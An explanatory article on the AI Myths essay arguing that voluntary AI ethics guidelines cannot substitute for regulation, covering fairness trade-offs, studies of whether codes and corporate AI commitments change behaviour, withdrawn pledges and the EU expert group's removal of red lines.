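# "Ethics guidelines will save us": the AI Myths critique of voluntary AI ethics principles

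## What is the AI Myths entry, and what does it argue?

AI ethics guidelines are published principles for developing or using artificial intelligence, such as fairness, transparency or respect for privacy, that companies, governments and professional bodies follow by choice. Breaking them carries no legal penalty in itself, whereas an authority or a court can enforce binding regulation with fines or bans. Dozens of guidelines appeared from about 2016, and by 2019 policymakers, companies and campaigners were arguing over whether they could substitute for law.

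"Ethics guidelines will save us" is a short essay on voluntary AI ethics guidelines, and its title states the belief it opposes. It appears on aimyths.org, a website on eight common misconceptions about AI. Daniel Leufer, a philosopher with a doctorate from KU Leuven in Belgium, ran the project. He concludes in the essay that guidelines will not be enough, however good the intentions behind them, and that governments must draw red lines, meaning outright prohibitions, around some uses of AI.

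### How the site came about

The idea dates from RightsCon 2019 in Tunis, a conference run by the digital rights organisation Access Now. Leufer joined a session there with people from civil society, international institutions, governments and companies who wanted to coordinate their work on AI and human rights. He recalls in Access Now's *Can we move beyond the AI hype to defend human rights?* that they found they were all spending a huge amount of time refuting the same mistaken claims, for instance that any regulation of AI must kill innovation. So they listed the most harmful ones.

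At the time, Leufer was applying for a fellowship from the Mozilla Foundation and the Ford Foundation, and the list suited his proposal. He held the fellowship from October 2019 to July 2020, hosted by Access Now. Early on, he put out a survey. In his appeal for responses, the Mozilla Foundation's *Dismantling AI myths and hype*, he asked which myths did the most harm "in the here and now", how to counter them, and who was already doing so. The site went live on 29 July 2020, during that year's online RightsCon.

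The other seven misconceptions are that AI has agency, that superintelligence is coming soon, that the term "AI" has a clear meaning, that AI can be objective or unbiased, that AI can solve any problem, that AI means shiny humanoid robots, and that nobody can regulate it. Most of these concern what the technology is or can do, while the ethics guidelines entry is about politics. In his Access Now post, Leufer explains its inclusion by saying that "AI ethics washing", the charge that companies use talk of ethics to dodge regulation, was among the issues with the most votes. AI Myths' *The project* describes a looser process, in which the team combined the survey results with further consultations. The accounts are compatible, but neither includes vote counts, so it is hard to tell how much of the choice was the respondents' and how much was Leufer's.

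### Guidelines in place of law

Leufer begins by limiting his subject to ethics guidelines as a form of governance, "typically presented as an alternative to regulation". He sets aside machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that can reason morally, and the ethics of superintelligence.

No company ever claimed in so many words that guidelines would save us, but some came close to the weaker version. In a 30-page white paper published in early 2019, Google held that the industry could avoid AI's downsides without more regulation "in the vast majority of instances", according to *Google's AI White Paper Calls for Self-Regulation, Not Laws* (Kaufman, 2019). This is the position Leufer has to refute.

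By 2020, researchers had compared large numbers of guidelines and found the same few themes recurring. Leufer's first objection is that this agreement was too easy to reach to be good evidence of an emerging moral consensus. Signing up to a vague principle is much easier for a company than changing how it does business, and companies would fight hard over the definition of fairness if committing to it had serious legal consequences. He repeats a joke that Facebook's line "we take your privacy seriously" would be more truthful with a comma before the last word. He also criticizes promises to "promote human values", because the values behind the worst atrocities in history were human values too.

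Fairness is Leufer's best example of a vague principle because the vagueness is partly mathematical. He notes that machine learning has 21 definitions of fairness and that researchers have proved some of them mutually exclusive, so two companies can commit to fairness "in conflicting ways". He does not show how such a conflict arises.

### Two firms, both fair

To see the conflict, suppose a lender uses software to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. It screens two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 50 would default, and in group B, 20 would. In each group, the software catches 80% of the defaulters, and 80% of its flags are correct.

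| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Defaulters the software flags | 40 | 16 |
| All flags | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

The firm that makes this software can call it fair because its flags are equally reliable in both groups and it misses the same share of defaulters in each. A rival firm can point to the bottom row and call the software unfair, since borrowers who repay are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B.

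If the rival builds a product with a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, it will wrongly flag 16 of the 80 reliable borrowers in group B. Even if it also catches all 20 defaulters there, only 20 of its 36 flags (56%) will be correct. Unless the product's flags in group A are just as unreliable, the first firm can return the accusation, even though both firms have signed the same principle and neither is lying.

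No amount of better engineering gets round this, short of perfect prediction. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that four quantities are tied together in any yes-or-no classifier:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR is the share of real cases that the classifier misses. In the lending example, the second factor is 0.25 and the third is 0.8 for both groups. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, and this difference alone makes the FPR 20% for group A and 5% for group B. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot have the same FPR, PPV and FNR for both groups.

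Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had reached a parallel result for scores, such as a 30% risk of default. They set three conditions. The first is that a score should mean the same in each group, so about 30% of the people who score 30% should have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the same should hold for people who do not have it. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true.

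Both papers responded to a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova reanalysed 6,150 defendants from ProPublica's data and found both observations correct. The reoffending rate in the data was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those rates, if the labels are equally reliable and miss equal shares of reoffenders in both groups, the formula shows that the false positive rate must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

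Leufer's phrase "mutually exclusive" is a little too strong, because the conflict comes in degrees. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) measured it for scores that are accurate on average across the whole population. They showed that a weighted sum of the violations of the three conditions equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups divide between the two outcomes, so a more accurate model has less total unfairness. However, in *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) proved that a model can pass every test on any finite list of fairness criteria and still fail some further test, so long as the data for the two groups differ at all. A company therefore can't settle whether its product is fair by publishing the tests it has passed.

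This mathematics constrains legislators as much as firms that write voluntary guidelines, and a statute that said only "be fair" would be as empty as a corporate principle. Someone has to choose a measure of fairness, and the sensible choice depends on the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended, so equal false positive rates matter most. For a medical score that a doctor reads, it matters most that a given score means the same thing for every patient. A firm that writes its own guidelines also chooses its own measure, and can change it when it becomes inconvenient. Leufer's argument needs a body whose choice is final for everyone, and he finds it in human rights law, which has "established mechanisms for resolving such ambiguities".

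### Practice and governance

The most useful part of the entry distinguishes between two things that people call AI ethics. The first happens inside a team, where developers talk to an ethicist or run their model through a tool such as IBM's Fairness 360 or Google's What-If tool, and perhaps improve the product. Leufer says this "can't be a bad thing in itself". The second happens at the level of institutions, where guidelines are supposed to govern what companies and states do. Leufer argues that when a signatory breaks a principle, little follows beyond a promise to do better.

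He applies this to governments as well as companies. Several governments signed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while investing in live facial recognition in public spaces.

The distinction narrows the claim a good deal. Leufer already grants that ethics training might make engineers more careful, so a study showing that it does would not refute him. Refuting him would require a case where a guideline stopped a signatory from doing something it badly wanted to do.

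Leufer doubts that hiring ethicists can join the two levels, although the consultancy KPMG put the job on its list of the top five AI hires for 2019. He argues that an employee has little power over a profitable product, especially when the honest advice is to scrap it. His example is Clearview AI, an American company whose software matches a photograph of a face against a vast collection of images gathered from the web. He thinks no adjustment could make that product ethical and that it "simply shouldn't exist", which he notes is unlikely to be taken as constructive feedback at a team meeting. He also doubts that an outside board would work, because he cannot see Facebook or Twitter following advice to change the business model they depend on.

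This is plausible, but Leufer mostly asserts it. His closest thing to evidence is a quotation in his bibliography about a Google ethics board that had no veto over projects and dissolved almost immediately after an outcry over its members. People inside a company can sometimes stop a product, however. Kaufman notes that in 2018 Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, after employees protested. But they protested in numbers, and Leufer credits the tech worker movement with much of the progress on prohibiting harmful technologies. Maven doesn't contradict his pessimism, which is about ethicists acting alone.

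### Weighing harms, and refusing them

Leufer then turns to the guidelines' content. In the first of the seven AI principles it published in June 2018, Google said it would proceed where "the overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". Leufer asks who benefits and who is harmed. If Google's shareholders benefit and the people its technology is used on are harmed, he expects the benefits to count for more, especially when nobody has asked those people what they think.

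This reflects an older disagreement in moral philosophy. Utilitarian reasoning adds up gains and losses across everyone, so a large enough benefit to many people can justify harming a few. Deontological reasoning holds that some acts are wrong whatever good comes of them. Leufer considers corporate principles utilitarian and human rights deontological. The human rights researchers McGregor and Ng (2018) had raised the same objection in *Google's new principles on AI need to be better at protecting human rights*, within days of the principles' release. They wrote that a company cannot build AI that benefits some people at the expense of the human rights of a few. They also noted that the principles did not explain how anyone harmed could bring a claim.

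Leufer is somewhat unfair to Google here because he quotes only the first principle. The same document listed four kinds of AI that Google would not build, including weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose contravenes human rights. Those look like red lines. But the first item on the list, technologies likely to cause overall harm, still involved weighing, since Google would proceed wherever it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google was also the only judge of its own compliance and, because the list was voluntary, could withdraw it, as it did in 2025. The episode supports Leufer's point about enforcement better than his point about utilitarianism.

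He therefore argues that governments and international institutions should prohibit certain uses of AI, "from biometric surveillance to predictive policing", and set up safeguards and accountability for the rest. He thinks human rights law is the best guide to which uses to prohibit, because it starts with which harms are unacceptable. As a model, he cites E. Tendayi Achiume, then the UN's special rapporteur on racism, who had called for an immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use of surveillance technology. He also warns that people who work to make facial recognition less biased may end up legitimising it, when they should have rejected it altogether.

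The governments that Leufer asks to set the limits include those he has just criticised for endorsing the OECD principles while rolling out facial recognition. These governments buy the systems he wants stopped. Human rights law partly answers this problem because it also binds states and courts can apply it against them, but someone still has to bring the case and the state has to obey the judgment.

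### A floor for everyone

The entry explains why a bad company would ignore its guidelines, but it explains less about why a well-meaning one might. A companion page on the site, *We can't regulate AI*, offers a reason. Rachel Jang and Kathryn Mueller, two students from a Harvard Law School clinic, each wrote half of the page, and Leufer edited both halves. Jang writes that regulation "sets a floor for all companies", so a firm can spend money on responsible AI without fearing that a competitor will skip the expense and charge less. Without that floor, she argues, competition on price can become a race to the bottom.

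Jang mainly disputes the belief that politicians understand too little about AI to regulate it. She points out that members of the US Congress did not need to know how a steam engine worked to require, in 1887, that railway fares be "reasonable and just". Law can likewise address who uses an AI system, for what purpose and on whom, without regulating the code. Mueller, whose half deals with the fear that regulation kills innovation, cites seat belts, which carmakers resisted and which are now standard in every car. Both are wary of the technology companies that had begun to ask for regulation themselves. Mueller mentions the suspicion that large firms want rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow.

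### The ZDNet objection

The sharpest early criticism of the site came within three days of its launch, from the technology journalist Tiernan Ray at ZDNet. In *Myth-busting AI won't work*, Ray (2020) argued that people hold myths because they face something unknown, and that most people have no idea how AI functions as a science or a technology. Debunking a myth would therefore leave them with nothing to put in its place. He blamed journalists, companies and scientists for never having explained the basics, starting with the computer itself. Leufer's team wrote in the site's opening statement that misunderstandings make AI opaque to the public, but Ray thought the opacity came first and caused the misunderstandings.

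On that second point, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. In his Mozilla Foundation appeal, Leufer counted myths as one of several causes of opacity, along with neural networks that are hard to interpret and companies that claim trade secrecy. He also wrote of helping civil society organisations and people who shape policy, many of whom have some knowledge to fall back on. But the launch announcement, Mozilla Foundation's *AI Myths*, added "everyday consumers" to the audience, and for them Ray's worry is serious.

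Ray's objection has much less force against the entry on ethics guidelines. A reader who has never heard of gradient descent, the procedure by which most AI models learn, can still see that a promise without a penalty is easy to break. People judge such promises from banks and oil companies all the time. Ray himself specifically praised the site's critique of how obfuscation lets people escape responsibility for what they do to one another, which is close to this entry's main argument. His objection does apply in two places. Readers can't follow the argument about rival definitions of fairness without some grasp of error rates, which Leufer does not explain. And deciding whether a product needs safeguards or a ban can depend on knowing what it can do. In his Access Now post, Leufer gives the example of cameras that a São Paulo metro operator installed to read passengers' emotions. Part of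 the case against them was that there is no scientific basis for detecting emotion from faces, and a reader has to know that to follow the argument.

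## How many guidelines are there, and do they change what companies do?

In the AI Myths entry, Leufer gives three counts to show how quickly guidelines multiplied. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena identified 84 documents, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center found eight common themes in a set of 36, including privacy, accountability and human control of technology. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, listed more than 160. Corrêa and colleagues later reviewed 200 guidelines.

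The totals differ partly because the compilers defined "guideline" differently. For *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) searched six databases and kept only 21 documents, excluding anything more than five years old, most documents about a single country, and most corporate policies. AlgorithmWatch accepted submissions from anyone, and its list includes a New York Times article and a set of principles from Užupis, an artists' quarter of Vilnius that has declared itself a republic. The documents also vary widely in length. Among Hagendorff's 21, Microsoft's principles had 75 words and one edition of the guidelines from the engineering association IEEE had 108,092.

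The documents are more uniform in what they cover. Hagendorff found privacy, accountability and fairness in 17 of the 21 he reviewed, while two dealt with protecting whistleblowers and one with hidden costs such as the low-paid work of labelling data. He noticed that the most common topics were those for which engineers already had technical fixes or could develop them. The Berkman Klein researchers also found agreement, but they wrote, in a passage Leufer quotes, that a set of principles on its own is "unlikely to be more than gently persuasive", and that its impact depends on the laws, policies and professional habits around it.

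### Ten documents with enforcement

Leufer used the total from AlgorithmWatch's inventory but left out a finding that would have helped his case more. In April 2020, three months before his site went live, *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reported that only ten of the 160-odd documents (about 6%) had practical enforcement mechanisms. AlgorithmWatch had found three or four at its first evaluation in 2019.

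The count of ten binding documents may be too high. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) defines a binding document as one whose issuer can sanction a breach, but it also includes companies with an ethics board that can at least question their decisions. One entry labelled binding is Google's external advisory council of 2019, which dissolved almost immediately. Canada's directive on automated decision-making fits the label better, since a government can give orders to its own departments. Google's AI principles, which Leufer criticises, are in the weaker category of voluntary commitments.

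The inventory can't support a claim much more precise than "very few". Its front page gives a total of 167 documents, but its background page gives 173. AlgorithmWatch never had dedicated funding for the project and stopped taking submissions in April 2024.

These counts show that guidelines multiplied and that hardly anyone attached consequences to them, but they can't show that guidelines have no effect. A penalty changes nothing if nobody ever imposes it, and a pledge without one may still change a company if its staff or outside critics keep quoting it to managers. AlgorithmWatch similarly wrote in 2019 that public pledges are "not meaningless" because employees, campaigners and academics can try to hold the signatories to them, though it still put the burden of proof on the signatories.

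Haas and Gießler seem to have been undecided about the value of guidelines. In their April 2020 article, they wondered whether guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce might do more harm than having none. In a background essay for the inventory, they warned readers not to underestimate the influence of such documents on research and development. Their example was algorithmic bias, which companies and institutions had come to discuss almost by default when they introduced an AI system. Bias did become a standard topic, but ProPublica's reporting on COMPAS and the research that followed it could explain the change just as well as guidelines could.

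### An experiment on software developers

Critics of guidelines often cite one experiment on whether they change behaviour. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing that has had a code of ethics since 1972. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

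Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told a random half only that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the other half that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and let them open the full text. All participants then responded to eleven scenarios, most of them adapted from real dilemmas that programmers had posted online. For each scenario, they chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

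One scenario drew on the lawsuit between the self-driving car company Waymo and Uber, which began after an engineer took code home. Participants could copy work data to a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 84% chose to stay late, both in the group that had seen the code of ethics (41 of 49) and in the group that had not (47 of 56). McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of the eleven scenarios, for students or for professionals.

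Hagendorff concluded from this that the effectiveness of ethical codes is "almost zero" and that they do not change the behaviour of people in the tech community. Emerson Murphy-Hill, the senior researcher on the experiment, was more careful. NC State's announcement (2018) quoted him as saying that the team was "unable to find any effect".

The experiment doesn't show that the code has no effect, mainly because it was small. With groups of 49 and 56 professionals, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect, by a standard calculation, only if the code shifted the share choosing a given answer by roughly 27 percentage points. Correcting for the eleven scenarios tested would raise that threshold. Few people would expect a page of principles to have so large an effect. On a scenario about collecting user data, 28% of the students who had seen the code chose the first option, against 44% of those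 who had not. The professionals differed in the same direction, 31% against 39%. These gaps may well be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to distinguish a real effect of that size from chance.

The comparison was also narrow because the control group had just read that their new employer cared about ethics. And participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do when a manager is waiting. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that the sample size and the reliance on stated intentions limit their study. They also cite eight earlier studies, none of which Hagendorff mentions. In six of these, from fields outside software, people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present. The other two found no significant effect.

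A side result suggests that people might learn more from a memorable scandal than from a code of ethics. Another scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made cars run more cleanly when it detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would build the cheating software, and the students who did not mention it were more willing to. But the researchers did not control who knew about Volkswagen, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

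In any case, Leufer's complaint is about how guidelines govern companies, and this experiment does not test that.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

A better test of that complaint came in 2023, when the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI from 15 companies. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the files of learned numbers that someone could steal and use to run the model.

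Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the wording of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point when its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

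The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but it does not fit the individual company scores.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

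The 53% figure is not the share of promises that companies kept. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose how would score zero. The companies had promised to publish such evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. Other scores overstate what the companies did. The commitment to label AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because half of the companies made no such models and got the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

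Companies may have kept some promises just by doing what they would have done anyway. All 16 reported what their models could do, for example, but a company that wants to sell a model will do that regardless. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments. The researchers recommend that signatories report after six months on what they did for each one, so that outsiders can judge whether anything changed.

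The study supports Leufer's claim about accountability more than his claim about behaviour. Two years after companies made these promises to the US government, researchers who went through hundreds of documents often could not tell whether the companies had kept them.

The closest thing to a follow-up in 2026 is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which measures something broader. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to early June, organised into 37 indicators. They gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The experts chose their own weights, so the grades are informed opinions. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and two of the indicators are whether a company engaged with the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The institute's record of which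 earlier promises the companies had withdrawn is more useful for judging guidelines.

### Promises that companies took back

Google's list of AI it would not build is the clearest example of an abandoned commitment, because the promise was specific. The company dropped the list when it rewrote its principles in February 2025 and faced no penalty. The Future of Life Institute describes a wider shift between 2024 and 2026, in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed bans on military uses and began seeking defence partnerships.

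The same four companies also weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a durable alternative.

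The promises may still have had some effect while they lasted. Google's list stood for more than six years and may have kept the company out of some contracts. But a limit that a company can remove when it starts to cost money is a poor substitute for the red lines Leufer wants. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 paper comparing several ways of governing AI, rates the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies as "failing" on four of six dimensions and "strained" on the other two. It gives US regulation of AI in medical devices no "failing" marks and only one "strained". One reason for the commitments' low rating is that companies design them, define the risks and select the criteria for evaluating themselves.

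Access Now, which had hosted Leufer's fellowship, reached a similar conclusion as a member of the Partnership on AI, an association that brought campaigners together with companies such as Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. It resigned in 2020, saying that the partnership had not changed its member companies' attitude or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now was hardly neutral, since it wanted bans that many of those companies opposed, but unlike most critics of the partnership, it had attended the meetings.

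### When a voluntary policy did change something

The best-documented evidence against the critique concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from September 2023. In it, the company promised to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone create a biological weapon.

Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with real changes. To meet its own standard, the company developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block material on chemical and biological weapons. It activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the original announcement, and some companies later built comparable classifiers.

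This is Anthropic's own account, and a company has an incentive to say that its policy works. The account is more believable because Anthropic also describes what went wrong. The thresholds were ambiguous, since tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly did not happen.

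In February 2026, Anthropic loosened the policy. The original version committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version dropped that pledge. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This reasoning is very close to Jang's argument for a legal floor.

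Anthropic argues that some of the higher safeguards may be impossible for any company to achieve alone. It says it could have defined them loosely enough to make compliance easy, but chose to admit the difficulty. That is a fair point, and openly changing a promise is better than quietly breaking it. Still, the pattern is awkward for defenders of voluntary rules, because Anthropic kept the safeguards that came at what it called "reasonable costs" and gave up the promise that might have stopped its work.

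Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to fit into that pattern. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US military demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and the company forfeited the contract rather than drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This kind of case would count against Leufer, because the company gave up something it presumably wanted in order to keep limits it had set for itself. It is hard to know how much credit belongs to a written rule and how much to the people running the company.

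The same episode also shows the weakness of a rule that a company interprets for itself. No outside body was responsible for checking whether the military's use of Anthropic's system had violated the company's red lines. When reporters later pressed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's possible role in a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate the red lines because a human had made the final decision.

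### From published frameworks to state law

Voluntary policies also gave legislators something to copy. In *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article by the news site Transformer, several people called the promises a good first step because they were quick and flexible and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. Companies' safety frameworks served roughly that purpose. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes them as a foundation for two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and for EU rules.

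SB 53 has required large developers to publish such a framework since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. A first violation of the RAISE Act can bring a fine of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue. Companies also still decide much of what they promise in their frameworks. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pause pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

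## Are guidelines a way to avoid regulation, and what do their defenders say?

Companies may also publish guidelines to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. Critics call this ethics washing, by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate what they do for the environment. The term is slightly older than the 2019 backlash to which Leufer dates it. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) credited it to Chris Marsden, a scholar of internet law who had used it at a Cambridge conference in May 2018. Wagner's own example was a panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for this.

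The best-known definition of ethics washing comes from Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who helped write the EU's guidelines. In slides for a European Parliament event, Metzinger (2019) defined it as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Because this definition includes motive, the charge is harder to prove than the claim that guidelines don't work.

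### What industry would accept

Leufer quotes at length from Rodrigo Ochigame, who spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. In a 2019 Intercept article, *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, Ochigame distinguished three ways to regulate a technology: no legal regulation, which leaves ethical principles voluntary; moderate regulation, which encourages or requires technical adjustments that do not conflict much with profits; and restrictive regulation, which curbs or bans the technology. Ochigame claimed that the tech industry tends to support the first two and oppose the third, and that talk of "ethical AI" makes this position possible.

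Leufer's description of this as a claim about "dodging regulation" is a little too simple. Ochigame thought that some big firms might even prefer moderate regulation to none, because they can afford the specialists needed to comply. A company that supports an AI law is therefore a counterexample only if it would probably lose a lot of business under that law.

Microsoft's lobbying in Washington state in 2019 fits the pattern, according to the Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, a reprint of a WIRED article. The company backed a bill that required sellers of facial recognition to let outsiders test it for accuracy and bias, and opposed another that put a moratorium on its use by state and local government. Legislators then toughened the first bill to require independent confirmation, before deployment, that the technology worked equally well for all skin tones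 and genders. Microsoft testified that this "would effectively ban" facial recognition. It also said it believed in strong regulation. It may have meant both, since a testing requirement amounts to a ban if no product can pass.

Ochigame's first-hand evidence is about the Partnership on AI, the association that Access Now later left. In 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California bill that would expand the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such tools outright, and one of them complained that the draft treated the issue as a technical one that better data could solve. Ito agreed in private that the partnership would "water down" his group's objections. But Ochigame also notes that none of the partnership's major firms sold these tools. They therefore had no product at stake, though they might have wanted to protect the general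 idea that technical fixes are enough.

### The deleted red lines

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and, as a second task, recommendations on policy and investment. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. With lobby associations included, industry had 26 of the 52 members. Only four members were experts in ethics.

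The imbalance was partly the Commission's choice. Its internal documents show that it first planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones (EUobserver, *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, 2022). At least nine of the academics and civil society members were also affiliated with institutions that had financial ties to large technology companies. Access Now, which had a seat, took money from such companies too. Leufer told EUobserver that Access Now criticised the companies heavily when there was reason to, but was not "an anti-tech lobby".

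Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando, had the task of defining red lines. After several workshops, they named research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring like China's, automated facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise. By Metzinger's account, the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, then told him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. He says industry representatives threatened to quit the group unless the word was dropped.

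In the first public draft, from December 2018, the proposed prohibitions had become "critical concerns". In a public comment, Microsoft praised the group for choosing "concerns" over "red lines". Microsoft had no seat of its own in the group but belonged to the lobby association DigitalEurope. The final guidelines of April 2019 contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable".

Much of this story comes from Metzinger, who lost the argument, but another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that DigitalEurope's director, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them but told WIRED the group's work had been balanced.

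In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019) defends the process, which she had coordinated for the Commission. She argues that no faction could impose its views on the others because the group adopted its guidelines by consensus. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but nobody did, including Metzinger. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because seeking consensus favours people who want to keep something out of a text over people who want to put something in. Industry members were using that advantage if they threatened to walk out.

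Smuha also says that disagreements often did not follow the lines between industry, academia and civil society. Her examples, which do not include red lines, are a principle of beneficence, or doing good, and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can. Klöver and Fanta's reporting supports her on general intelligence. They report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if a section on the long-term risks of AI stayed in, and that it shrank to a footnote. Academics as well as industry therefore got their way by threatening to leave.

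Metzinger overstated the loss when he complained that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. In the final version, the group still wrote that certain rights and principles, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that nobody should proceed with a system if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. But without red lines that specify prohibited uses in advance, developers have to recognise such cases themselves.

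Leufer reports Metzinger's accusation but leaves out his praise. In a commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *“Ethics washing” made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines lukewarm, deliberately vague and a compromise he was not proud of, but also "the best in the world on the subject". He could hold both views because he thought China and the United States had nothing comparable. He also called the guidelines' legal anchoring in European fundamental values "excellent", in a passage quoted by his sometime collaborator Häggström (2019) in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Two years later he told the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) that the basic European idea was still exactly right.

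### Delay, drift or good faith

Leufer writes in the AI Myths entry that the cause of the boom in guidelines after 2016 is "hard to say with certainty", and he offers the fear of regulation as one possibility. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits others. In 2015, for example, Google's photo app labelled a Black couple as gorillas. A scandal like that makes regulation more likely, but it also gives a company other reasons to publish principles, such as angry customers, unhappy staff or genuine embarrassment.

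The fight over red lines is better evidence, but it supports a slightly different claim. Industry representatives opposed prohibitions even in a document with no legal force. They would have had little reason to threaten a walkout over a word if they had thought the guidelines would have no effect. They probably expected the text to influence later law, so they were trying to shape regulation, which is different from delaying it.

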